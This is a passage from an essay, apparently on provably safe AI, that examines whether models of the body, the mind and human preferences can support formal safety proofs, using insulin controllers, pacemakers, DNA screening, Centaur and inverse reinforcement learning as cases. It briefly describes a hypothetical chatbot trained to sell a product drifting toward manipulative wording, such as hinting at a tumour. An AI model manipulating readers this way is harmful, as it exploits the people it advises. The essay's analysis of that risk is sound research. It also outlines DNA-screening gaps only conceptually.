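Success in simulation does not guarantee success in the body. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2008 version of the UVA/PADOVA simulator underestimated low glucose, the danger that the specification is about. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes a revised version in which insulin's effect grows stronger as glucose drops below its resting level. The revision also adds glucagon, a hormone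 that raises glucose. The first change makes a dangerous low more likely, and the second makes it less likely. The overnight proof by Chen and colleagues used equations with neither change, so someone would have to rerun the analysis to find out whether the proof still holds.

Dalla Man and colleagues add that the FDA had accepted both versions only for single-meal scenarios, because a virtual patient's parameters stayed the same all day. A 2017 version lets insulin sensitivity vary with the time of day and includes the rise in glucose that many patients have before breakfast, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*.

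The published equations have no term for illness, exercise or stress, all of which can change glucose levels substantially. An infection makes the body more resistant to insulin, and a long run makes it more sensitive. Other researchers have started to add such factors, though each addition makes the proof harder as well as making the model more realistic. Resalat and colleagues used data from 20 patients to build a simulator that includes exercise, and *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) presents a model of individual patients that can include sleep and activity.

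In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) respond to the same gap differently. Their system, which seven people have used, lets a neural network choose insulin doses. The network does not have to be verified, because a much simpler dosing rule runs beside it, and the network may deliver at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than that rule would. The researchers proved key functions of the dosing software correct. One of these functions takes 25 lines of code, compared with 1,192 in a popular open-source system. For the body, they rely on a check while the system runs, which compares the patient's actual response with the calculated one and treats a large difference as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. They concede that a wrong prediction within the three-hour limit could still cause low glucose. They aim to keep glucose below the threshold less than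 4 per cent of the time, not to rule out low glucose entirely.

### The heart as a timed automaton

Engineers verified pacemakers against models of the body before they turned to insulin. In 2012 Zhihao Jiang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania modelled the heart as a timed automaton, which is a set of states with clocks and rules for when it may move from one state to another. Their model describes only when the heart's chambers send electrical signals, not the muscle or blood. The next natural beat may come at any moment between a minimum and a maximum delay. The model is nondeterministic, meaning it assigns no probabilities to the behaviours it allows. A program can check that, for instance, the lower chambers never go longer than a second without either a natural beat or a pulse from the pacemaker.

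A crude heart model is good enough for verifying a pacemaker because timing is nearly all that a pacemaker can sense or change. The specification still needs care, because limits on heart rate can miss a dangerous loop. A paced beat can travel backwards into the upper chambers, where the pacemaker detects it as a new natural beat and delivers another pulse. The heart may then race for a long time while staying within the specified minimum and maximum rates.

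### Whether a DNA sequence could harm people

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that AI systems for biochemical design should produce only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans. Omohundro later settled for checking signatures, but the original demand is a good test of how far models of the body can go. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool and likes formal verification, thought the demand absurd. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he said it would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't know what all the DNA in a human being does.

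The state of whole-cell simulation suggests that he is right about the size of the gap, though the thousand years are rhetorical and AI may shorten them a good deal. Critics of the proposal usually cite a 2022 simulation from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign of a "minimal cell", a bacterium from which researchers had removed nearly every gene it did not need. The simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell with about two billion atoms, whereas a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

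The comparison is unfair in both directions. The Illinois researchers simulated chemical reactions and the movement of molecules, which takes far less computing than following two billion atoms, so the simulation was less detailed than the atom count suggests. But human cells are much bigger than this bacterium. A body has more than 10²⁷ atoms, over 10,000 times as many per cell as in the bacterium.

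Simulations of the minimal cell have improved since then. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* uses a newer model that covers a complete 105-minute cell cycle, including chromosome copying and cell division. Other groups model the cell's physical structure, though with large omissions. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* points out that two recent models leave out the proteins in the cell's interior and the electrical forces between molecules. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model cell assembled from 7,193 proteins and tens of thousands of smaller molecules, but at half the real diameter to keep the computation manageable.

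More computing power would not fill every gap. The simplest living thing that biologists have been able to make is a version of the minimal cell that makes only 438 proteins and needs nearly all of them. Yet *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* reports that the function of about 15 per cent of its genes is unknown. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

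A simulation is also not a proof. The figures for the 105-minute cycle are averages over 50 runs, but verification requires a region that contains every possible run, like the regions Chen and colleagues computed for ten variables.

Some models cover the whole body, but they do so by leaving out the cells. Drug developers use models that treat each organ as a tank and the bloodstream as the connection between tanks. These models can predict how much of a known drug will reach the liver, but not what an unfamiliar gene will do there. The virtual patients that regulators accept have an even narrower scope. The review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* presents the 2008 glucose simulator as the groundwork for the following two decades of work on the pancreas.

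### Refusing listed pathogens

Dalrymple and colleagues, like Tegmark and Omohundro, have a reply that needs no model of the body. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will not make certain known pathogens. The specification is that the machine does not make any order containing a sequence from a list of forbidden sequences. Checking an order only involves comparing strings of letters, and engineers know how to prove that a program does this correctly. Such a proof would be very valuable if the list included smallpox.

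Deciding what counts as being on the list is difficult. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and on average about three different groups encode the same building block of a protein. A protein with 100 building blocks can therefore be encoded by roughly 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, different DNA sequences. The machine can deal with this by translating each order into protein before comparing it with the list. But somebody could also change a few of the building blocks and get a slightly different protein that is just as dangerous. To know which changes matter, the designer needs a model of what the protein does in a human body, which the list was meant to make unnecessary.

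A buyer might also order a virus in harmless-looking pieces from several companies and join them together. A pathogen that nobody has seen before would not be on any list, and the worry is that AI systems will design new ones.

The designer could instead list the sequences that biologists already consider harmless and let the machine make only those. This is over-approximation, because it treats everything unknown as dangerous. It has the same drawback as moving the light curtain far enough back to allow for a sprinter. Researchers often order synthetic DNA to try a sequence that nobody has tried, and this machine would be unable to make it.

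### Why glucose is easier than DNA

The insulin proofs need only three to ten variables because food, insulin and the liver account for most of the change in glucose over one night. No such short list covers the effects of an arbitrary DNA sequence, which might encode a virus, a toxin, or a change to a patient's own cells that does nothing for years. Each of these works through different parts of the body.

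A glucose sensor also gives the controller a new reading every five minutes, so if the model is slightly wrong, the error shows up in the readings and the pump can correct for it before it grows. Nobody can measure a whole body in the detail that simulating an infection would need, and by the time a patient has symptoms, the sequence already exists and may have spread.

Even for the same patient and variable, a proof about one night doesn't cover the damage that years of high glucose do to the kidneys, heart and nerves. Chaining such proofs over 20 years would require about 7,300 of them. In that time the patient would age, fall ill and perhaps start exercising more, so the parameters would eventually leave the range the proofs assume.

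Doctors agree to define low blood sugar as a glucose level below 70 mg/dL. This threshold is a convention, and a person at 69 may feel well, but it gives the verifier a number to check. There is no equivalent threshold for classifying DNA sequences as harmful. A gene therapy can cure a fatal disease while slightly raising the patient's risk of cancer, and even a perfect simulation of her body would not determine whether the therapy's DNA sequence should count as harmful.

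## Formal models of the human mind and human behaviour

The insulin proofs covered every meal up to a certain size, whatever the patient's reason for eating it, so they didn't require a model of her mind. A chatbot that gives advice is harder to verify because it affects people through what they think.

Suppose the specification is that a chatbot must never give advice that turns out to harm the person who reads it. A man with a headache asks how many paracetamol tablets he can take. The chatbot replies with the usual limit for adults, which is one or two 500-milligram tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. To prove that this reply meets the specification, the world model would have to predict:

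- what he takes the reply to mean, for instance whether he thinks the count starts again at midnight
- whether he believes it
- what he then does, including whether he also takes a cold remedy that contains paracetamol
- what the drug does to his body, given his weight, his liver and how much he drinks
- what he would have done without the reply, since advice does not harm someone who would have fared just as badly without it
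- whether the chatbot manipulated him

Manipulation is especially hard to detect with a model. Suppose the chatbot also recommends an expensive brand, and the man buys it. He may have bought it because the chatbot told him, correctly, that it works faster, or because the chatbot hinted that his headache could be a tumour. The purchase is the same either way, so a model that only predicts purchases cannot distinguish the two cases. Dalrymple and colleagues add that "harm" is itself a vague term, and that people disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone was harmed.

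Researchers could try to build the model by training a program to predict people's choices or by copying the brain in enough detail. They could also make the proof cover a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting which one will occur.

### Predicting choices with a language model

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known predictor, Centaur. The researchers built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Many of these experiments are games, such as finding out which of two slot machines pays better. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as a transcript of the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose, and trained the model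 to predict only the choices.

The main test used data from a tenth of the participants, who had been held back from training. If a model gives probability p to the choice a person made, its score for that choice is −ln p, so lower is better. Centaur's average score was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. The typical probability that Centaur gave to a person's choice was therefore e^−0.44, or about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the psychologists' models.

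Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama in unfamiliar settings, such as when a game about spaceships became one about magic carpets, or when a slot-machine game gained a third machine. It still beat Llama on logic questions from a law-school admission test, a subject absent from its training, but the typical probability it gave to people's answers was only 19 per cent.

This is impressive as psychology, but a proof needs far greater accuracy. At 64 per cent per choice, the probability of correctly predicting ten choices in a row is about 1 per cent.

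Larger models might not predict behaviour in familiar experiments much better. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. One with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur on new participants, and the larger ones did only slightly better. Performance may have levelled off because some human behaviour can't be predicted from a transcript, although Oh and Gobet cannot rule out that the training method sets the limit. On 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the fourteen beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices. Oh and Gobet therefore treat the models as unvalidated beyond the kinds of experiment in Psych-101. Those experiments mostly study learning and decision-making, with little social psychology, and their participants come largely from rich Western countries.

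Predicting a particular person is harder still. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Centaur and leading general-purpose systems such as Claude Opus 5. Each model received a person's answers to 49 questions of a personality survey and predicted the answer to the remaining one from five options. The best model was right 49 per cent of the time. When the models had only demographic facts about the person, such as age and gender, the best was right 32 per cent of the time.

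Centaur ranked second at matching the spread of answers across a population, but 18th at predicting individuals. The leading general-purpose models were better at predicting individuals, but their predictions varied too little, with a standard deviation only 53 to 70 per cent of that of real people's answers. This is a serious flaw here because the specification protects whoever reads the advice, and a model with too little variety leaves out the unusual readers who are most likely to come to harm.

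*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that the further training that turns a language model into a useful assistant makes it worse at imitating people. This suggests that developers can't rely on the chatbot itself to simulate its readers.

### Whether Centaur models cognition

Psychologists criticized Centaur almost immediately, in part for taking a shortcut. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat themselves. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did, although a person following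 the order would have pressed only J.

The shortcut cannot fully explain Centaur's predictions, which were better with the real instructions, as Liu and Ding acknowledge. Oh and Gobet kept the layout of the transcripts but blanked out what participants saw and the feedback they got. Their models lost about three quarters of their gains from training and fell below chance, so they must have been using that information. Even so, the test with "J" is worrying for anyone who wants to verify a chatbot. Verification means varying the chatbot's reply and working out how the reader's behaviour changes, and in that test a complete change of instructions changed the predictions far too little.

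Another criticism of Centaur is about how it behaves when it runs on its own. In the main test, it saw a person's real choices so far and had to predict only the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* why that can mislead. For example, one slot machine in a game might pay out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, until the rates swap halfway through. A model that always predicts "same as last time" will be right about a real player on nearly every turn, because the player switches only occasionally. But if the model plays the game itself, it never switches, even after the rates swap.

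Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game, and in some runs it never switched. Binz and colleagues had reported better results in another slot-machine game, where Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues simulated that game too, and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more turns left. The disagreement matters because a world model of a conversation has to generate the reader's side from beginning to end, with no real person to correct it after each turn.

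The broadest criticism of Centaur is that it contains no theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They point out that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to reproduce data showing this pattern. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make Centaur behave in highly implausible ways. Its short-term memory and reaction times also differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

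How much this matters depends on the question. Namazova and colleagues note that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely useful although it does not model how proteins fold. Similarly, a program could predict how many tablets the man will take without reproducing his reasoning. But whether the chatbot manipulated him depends on how he reached his decision, which Centaur does not explain.

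### Copying the brain

An emulation of the brain would contain the process that Centaur lacks. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's behaviour, while an emulation does so by reproducing the behaviour's internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would contain the writer's memory of the event, or report that there was none.

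In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping one cubic millimetre of human cortex. It contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the connections between neurons, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about a million times larger, so mapping it in the same detail would take about 1.4 billion terabytes. Software traced the cells, and people had checked only a few hundred of them for mistakes. One of the project's leaders thought a whole human brain was unlikely to be mapped within the next few decades, though AI could bring that forward.

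AI has made mapping nervous systems much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map, of a tiny worm's nervous system, cost 16,500 dollars per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about 100 dollars per neuron. At 100 dollars per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. By late 2025, researchers had complete maps of several adult fruit fly brains. They had also imaged and traced whole brains of zebrafish larvae, but had not finished correcting the errors.

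Researchers cannot reliably work out from a wiring diagram alone how strongly each connection acts or what makes each neuron fire. They also need recordings from living brains, but no method can yet record every signal from even 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Most models also leave out the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Computing power is a smaller problem, since large clusters of processors have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain. However, those simulations used simplified neurons and lacked the measurements needed to resemble any particular person's brain.

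Mapping also destroys the brain, since researchers have to cut it into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimetre, so the man with the headache could not supply a map of his own brain before asking his question. The verifier would have to rely on maps of other people's brains, and somebody would have to show that he reacts as those people would.

### Accuracy against readability

Even with a perfect emulation of a human brain, the verifier would still have to work out which activity among billions of neurons corresponds to believing the chatbot or feeling frightened. Dalrymple and colleagues have a broader doubt of this kind about any model of people, and they suggest that in some cases there may be a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and readability.

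An accurate model of an AI system's users would arguably itself be an artificial general intelligence, because a program that could predict what a good engineer would type in response to any request could do the engineer's job. The developer would then have two very capable and probably unreadable systems, the AI system and the model of its users, and would need to trust the model in order to prove anything about the AI system.

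In small experiments the trade-off sometimes disappears. In one experiment analysed by Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated a candidate rule in which people count the good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule predicted choices less accurately than Centaur. The researchers examined the cases that only Centaur predicted correctly and found that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new rule fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and was still easy to understand.

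Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, tried the same thing across 137 experiments. They built a model called CORE from a few established ideas about memory and learning. In simplified form, each layer of the model updates its memory H by the rule

H_new = αH_old + β(x − x̂)kᵀ

Here x is the model's current input, k is a cue attached to it, and x̂ is what the memory predicts for that cue. α sets how much of the old memory the model keeps, and β sets how strongly it writes the new item. If the memory already predicts x perfectly, the model stores nothing new.

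CORE has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur, yet its total error in predicting new sessions was a third lower. The comparison may overstate CORE's advantage, because its training data came from Psych-201, a larger successor to the collection that Binz and colleagues originally used to train Centaur. When Binz and Schulz ran the experiments with CORE in place of human participants, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies had found in people.

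These results count against a strict trade-off, at least for behaviour such as pressing buttons in a laboratory. But CORE is only partly readable. Its update rule fits on one line, but Binz and Schulz had to run further experiments to find out how its learned numbers set α, β and k. CORE was also weakest at language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12 effects and missed, for example, the effect of wording on people's answers to moral dilemmas. Binz and Schulz think this is because CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments and lacks what people learn elsewhere. A model of someone reading advice would need that knowledge, and the known way to supply it is to train a huge language model, which nobody can read.

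### Allowing for a set of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling human behaviour nondeterministically, as the pacemaker proofs did for the heart. The model gives each person a set of behaviours, and the proof must cover all of them. The model stays readable because it only has to include the behaviour that occurs, not predict it.

A self-driving car shows what this costs. A pedestrian is standing d metres to the side of the car's path. B contains every movement they could make at a speed of up to w, including stepping straight into the road. The specification is that the car never hits anyone while it is moving. If the car travels at speed v, takes r seconds to react and brakes at a rate a, it comes to a stop r + v/a seconds after the pedestrian first moves. The pedestrian needs at least d/w seconds to reach its path. The car therefore meets the specification if

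v ≤ a(d/w − r)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the highest speeds this rule allows are:

| Distance from the car's path | Pedestrian walks fast (2 m/s) | Pedestrian runs (6 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 33 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 1 metre | 8 km/h | The car must not move |

If B has no limit on pedestrian speed, the car can never move near people. A rule that accounted for how far ahead the pedestrian is would soon have the same problem on a busy street. To get a useful car, the designer has to shrink B, perhaps by assuming that an adult who is standing still will not sprint into traffic. This assumption is nearly always true, but nothing in the proof supports it, and it fails when somebody runs after a dog.

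The car itself can make such an assumption false. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Pedestrians who learn that these cars always stop might also step out more often. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the car check as it drives whether the assumptions still hold, and switch to a more cautious backup system when they do not.

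For physical safety, then, nondeterminism addresses the problem of readability fairly well, although it makes the car slower. The model of the pedestrian is a single maximum speed, like the light curtain's K, and the car's sensors can often detect when somebody is about to exceed it.

### Nondeterminism and persuasion

The same method works much less well for the man with the headache. Let h(reply) be 1 if he comes to harm after reading a reply and 0 if he does not, and let h(none) be 1 if he comes to harm without a reply and 0 if he does not. The reply harms him if h(reply) = 1 and h(none) = 0.

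If B allows him to do anything, it includes a man who takes a safe dose when he gets no reply but swallows the whole packet when he reads this reply. The same is true of every possible reply, including "Ask a pharmacist", so only a chatbot that never answers meets the specification.

The designer could shrink B by assuming that a reader either follows the advice exactly or ignores it. The reply about paracetamol would then pass verification for a healthy adult, unless he is also taking the cold remedy. The designer could have the chatbot ask about other medicines first, but the proof would then also depend on the unproved assumptions that he knows what is in them and answers truthfully.

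Behaviours in B can also involve probabilities, so the designer might assume that at most one reader in 10,000 misunderstands the dose. The proof would then allow up to 100 misunderstandings among a million readers. This is reasonable for one fixed sentence about paracetamol, because researchers can show it to many people and count the mistakes. But a chatbot keeps writing new sentences, and the designer would need a limit that holds for all of them.

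A limit on readers' reactions is also less reliable than a limit on walking speed. The car's design doesn't affect how fast people can walk, but a persuasive reply is meant to change what the reader does. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to sell the expensive brand, and tests on ordinary advertisements suggest that no more than one reader in ten will buy it. Training favours whatever wording sells best, so it pushes the chatbot towards replies for which that limit is wrong.

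Making B larger does not help with manipulation either, because B lists what the man might do but not why he does it. The designer could instead restrict the chatbot's words, for instance by banning false statements and invented deadlines, which would prevent a good deal of manipulation without any model of the reader's mind. But "A headache can be a symptom of a brain tumour" is true, and it might still frighten the man into buying the expensive tablets. If a rule always banned that sentence, the chatbot could not use it to warn a man who did have a tumour. Banning it only when it manipulated somebody would require a model of the reader's mind.

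## Deriving a person's goals for a specification

A specification of human values has to state what a person wants, which even a program that predicted all of that person's choices would not do. People find it hard to write down their own goals completely, so many AI researchers try to infer them from behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, higher for what the person wants more. In reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, infers the reward function from the behaviour.

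Inferring rewards from behavior works well in engineering. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-driving vehicles that use rewards inferred from expert drivers in places they have never driven. But a specification needs the driver's real goals, which are unnecessary for someone who only wants to imitate the driver, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

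### Strong preferences and careful choices

Suppose a home assistant orders food for a man, and its developer wants to prove that it orders what he wants. The assistant has watched him choose between cake and fruit many times, and he took the cake 90 per cent of the time. If he always picked what he wanted most, he would never have picked the fruit, so the developer needs a formula that allows for mistakes. The usual one makes the probability of an option proportional to an exponential of its reward:

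P(a) ∝ exp(β·R(a))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, and β measures how carefully the man chooses. If β is zero he chooses at random, and if it is large he nearly always takes the option with the higher reward. For cake and fruit,

P(cake) / P(fruit) = exp(β·(R(cake) − R(fruit))) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

β × (R(cake) − R(fruit)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The choices fix this product, but not the two numbers in it:

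| The man | β | R(cake) − R(fruit) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers cake but chooses carelessly | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Slightly prefers cake and chooses carefully | 5 | 0.44 |
| Prefers fruit but tends to take what he wants less | −1 | −2.2 |

Observing a thousand more choices would make the 90 per cent figure more precise, but all three descriptions would still fit. The last one fairly describes a man on a diet who can't resist cake and wishes he could. The assistant should order fruit for him, but cake if either of the other two descriptions is true.

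A good fit to a person's behaviour is also no evidence that the formula correctly describes that person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a version of the formula for people who plan ahead can fit any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. The reward function that makes it fit need not be the person's real one.

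### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

A single number, β, describes people's mistakes only crudely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether a better description would solve the problem by considering every possible description at once. They call a person's behaviour in all situations the policy, π. A planner, p, is any rule that turns a reward function, R, into a policy, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. An observer who knows π has to find the pair (p, R) that produced it, where p(R) = π.

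Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Watching for longer can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy.

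A planner that ignores its input is obviously contrived, and scientists who have several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, K(p, R), by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then give three absurd pairs that fit any behaviour whatsoever:

- The man wants nothing, and his planner produces π regardless.
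- He wants to do exactly what he does. R gives 1 to whatever action he takes and 0 to every other action, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- He wants to avoid everything he does. R gives −1 to whatever action he takes and 0 to the rest, and he always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring simplicity does not get rid of them. Take any pair (p, R) that fits, including the true one. Running p on R gives π, so a program that outputs the pair needs only a short addition to output π. Another short addition turns π into any of the absurd pairs. If c is the total length of the additions, then

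K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds for every pair that fits, so the absurd pairs are within c of the simplest one.

The same argument applies to the man's goals and their exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) fits his behavior whenever (p, R) does. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the man wants cake or wants to avoid it.

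The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-symbol name, but they would need to know the true pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann make what seems a fair assumption, that the language can briefly express basic operations such as changing a sign or finding the largest number in a list.

They also argue, without proof, that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs need none of this, because under the first two nothing the man does is a mistake, and under the third everything he does is. This argument is probably right, but the result is bad enough without it, because the true pair can never be simpler than the absurd ones by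 more than c.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this ambiguity about preferences with physics, where a physicist can use either of two theories that make the same predictions about everything. The assistant can predict the man perfectly and still has to decide whether to order the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that the man's behaviour can't rule out.

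### What unlimited data leaves open

Joar Skalse, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Alessandro Abate assume, more hopefully, that the noisy-choice formula describes the man exactly, β is positive, and the data are unlimited. In their version the man also looks ahead, so R(a) becomes the total reward he can expect after doing a, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1.

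Skalse and Abate prove that the data then determine the reward function up to two kinds of change. One adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ can be any function of the situation. Over a sequence of moves, the added terms cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the man started, so they never affect which choice is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes conventions that economists and machine-learning researchers use to pick one reward function from those that fit the data, but following a convention doesn't ensure that the function picked is the man's own.

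The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the man takes a bus to work that is on time nine mornings in ten. These reward functions all give the bus ride an average reward of 0.9, so they all lead to the same behaviour:

| Reward function | On time | Late | Average if 90% on time | Average if 89% on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
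| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| C | −1,000 | 9,009 | 0.9 | 100.99 |

As long as the bus is on time 90 per cent of the time, it makes no difference which reward function the assistant uses. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the formula is right and the environment stays the same, the learnt reward function ranks all policies correctly. This is an important reply to the worry about ambiguity, because much of the ambiguity never affects a decision.

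But if the bus becomes slightly less punctual, an assistant that uses C will conclude that the ride is now over a hundred times better. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee holds after even a tiny change in how the world responds to actions, because the learnt reward function can then be as far from the true one as their scale for comparing reward functions allows. C is bizarre, and limiting the size of rewards would reduce the damage, but the man's surroundings will change, in part because he now has an assistant.

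### Wrong assumptions about the person

Nobody fits the formula exactly. If the developer uses the wrong positive value of β, which is a common error, every reward is too large or too small by the same factor, but the ranking of policies is still correct. Skalse and Abate prove that no other error about the man is guaranteed to leave the ranking correct under this formula. If the developer instead assumes that he always makes the best choice, any error about him can make the ranking wrong.

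A small error in γ can greatly distort the goals the assistant infers. Suppose ten minutes of exercise today would make the man healthier a year from now, and he exercises on half of all days. According to the formula, the effort and the discounted benefit must then be equal. If γ is 0.99 per day, a benefit 365 days away counts for only 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.5 per cent, of its full value, so better health must be worth about 39 times the effort to him. If the assistant assumes that γ is 0.999, an error of less than 1 per cent, it concludes that better health is worth only 1.4 times the effort, and so undervalues his health by a factor of 27.

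Skalse and Abate show that even small errors in the discount factor γ can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Real people may not discount at a constant rate. Experiments suggest that they discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, and none of the three standard models in inverse reinforcement learning allows for this.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the reward function inferred from it. The proof covers only people who hardly care about anything, and Skalse and Abate think such people are unlikely.

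These results describe the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. In 2021 experiments, Lawrence Chan and two colleagues found that wrong assumptions could lead to large errors but better assumptions reduced them. That is encouraging for building a helpful assistant. But a proof has to cover the worst case, and Skalse and Abate say that no realistic model of how people choose will ever be free of error.

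The man may also still be finding out what he likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose choices become good only in the long run. In general, an observer can infer this person's favourite option in each situation, but not how the person ranks the rest. The assistant would learn to order cake, but not what to order when the cake had sold out. Assuming that the person's choices follow the noisy-choice formula restores a guarantee about the whole reward function, but someone still learning their preferences could follow the formula perfectly only if they already knew how good every option was.

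### Adding assumptions and asking questions

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think their theorem is a reason for despair. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building them into the system. For example, a developer could assume that β is positive, or that a choice was a mistake if the man sincerely regrets it later.

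Some such assumption is unavoidable, and many are sensible. But the assumption becomes part of the specification, and nobody can tell from the man's behaviour whether it is right. The two examples conflict when he regrets nearly every slice of cake. People also disagree about what is rational. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a famous puzzle involving gambles. Their answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

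Another reply is to collect other kinds of data. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that passive records may not be enough. Suppose two men would leave exactly the same records, but only one wants cake in the house. A procedure that uses only the records will answer "cake" with the same probability, q, for both. It is right about the first man with probability q and about the second with probability at most 1 − q, so for at least one of them it is right at most half the time. More records of the same kind don't help, but a reliable statement from the man or an experiment could settle the matter.

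Asking a person what he wants usually works in everyday life, but it does not escape Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because what he says is part of his behaviour. He may say "fruit" because he wants fruit or because his doctor is in the room. The developer has to assume that he knows what he wants and answers honestly, which is another normative assumption, though a more plausible one than most. He may also have no answer to give. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a perfectly rational person who has to choose between options she can't compare will appear to make random mistakes.

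Watching the man in different surroundings helps with some ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that a learnt reward function will carry over to new surroundings if the observer has seen the person in surroundings that differ enough from each other. A few weeks of bad bus service would show that the man does not have reward function C, but not whether he wants the cake he keeps eating, since negating both the planner and the reward function leaves his behaviour the same everywhere.

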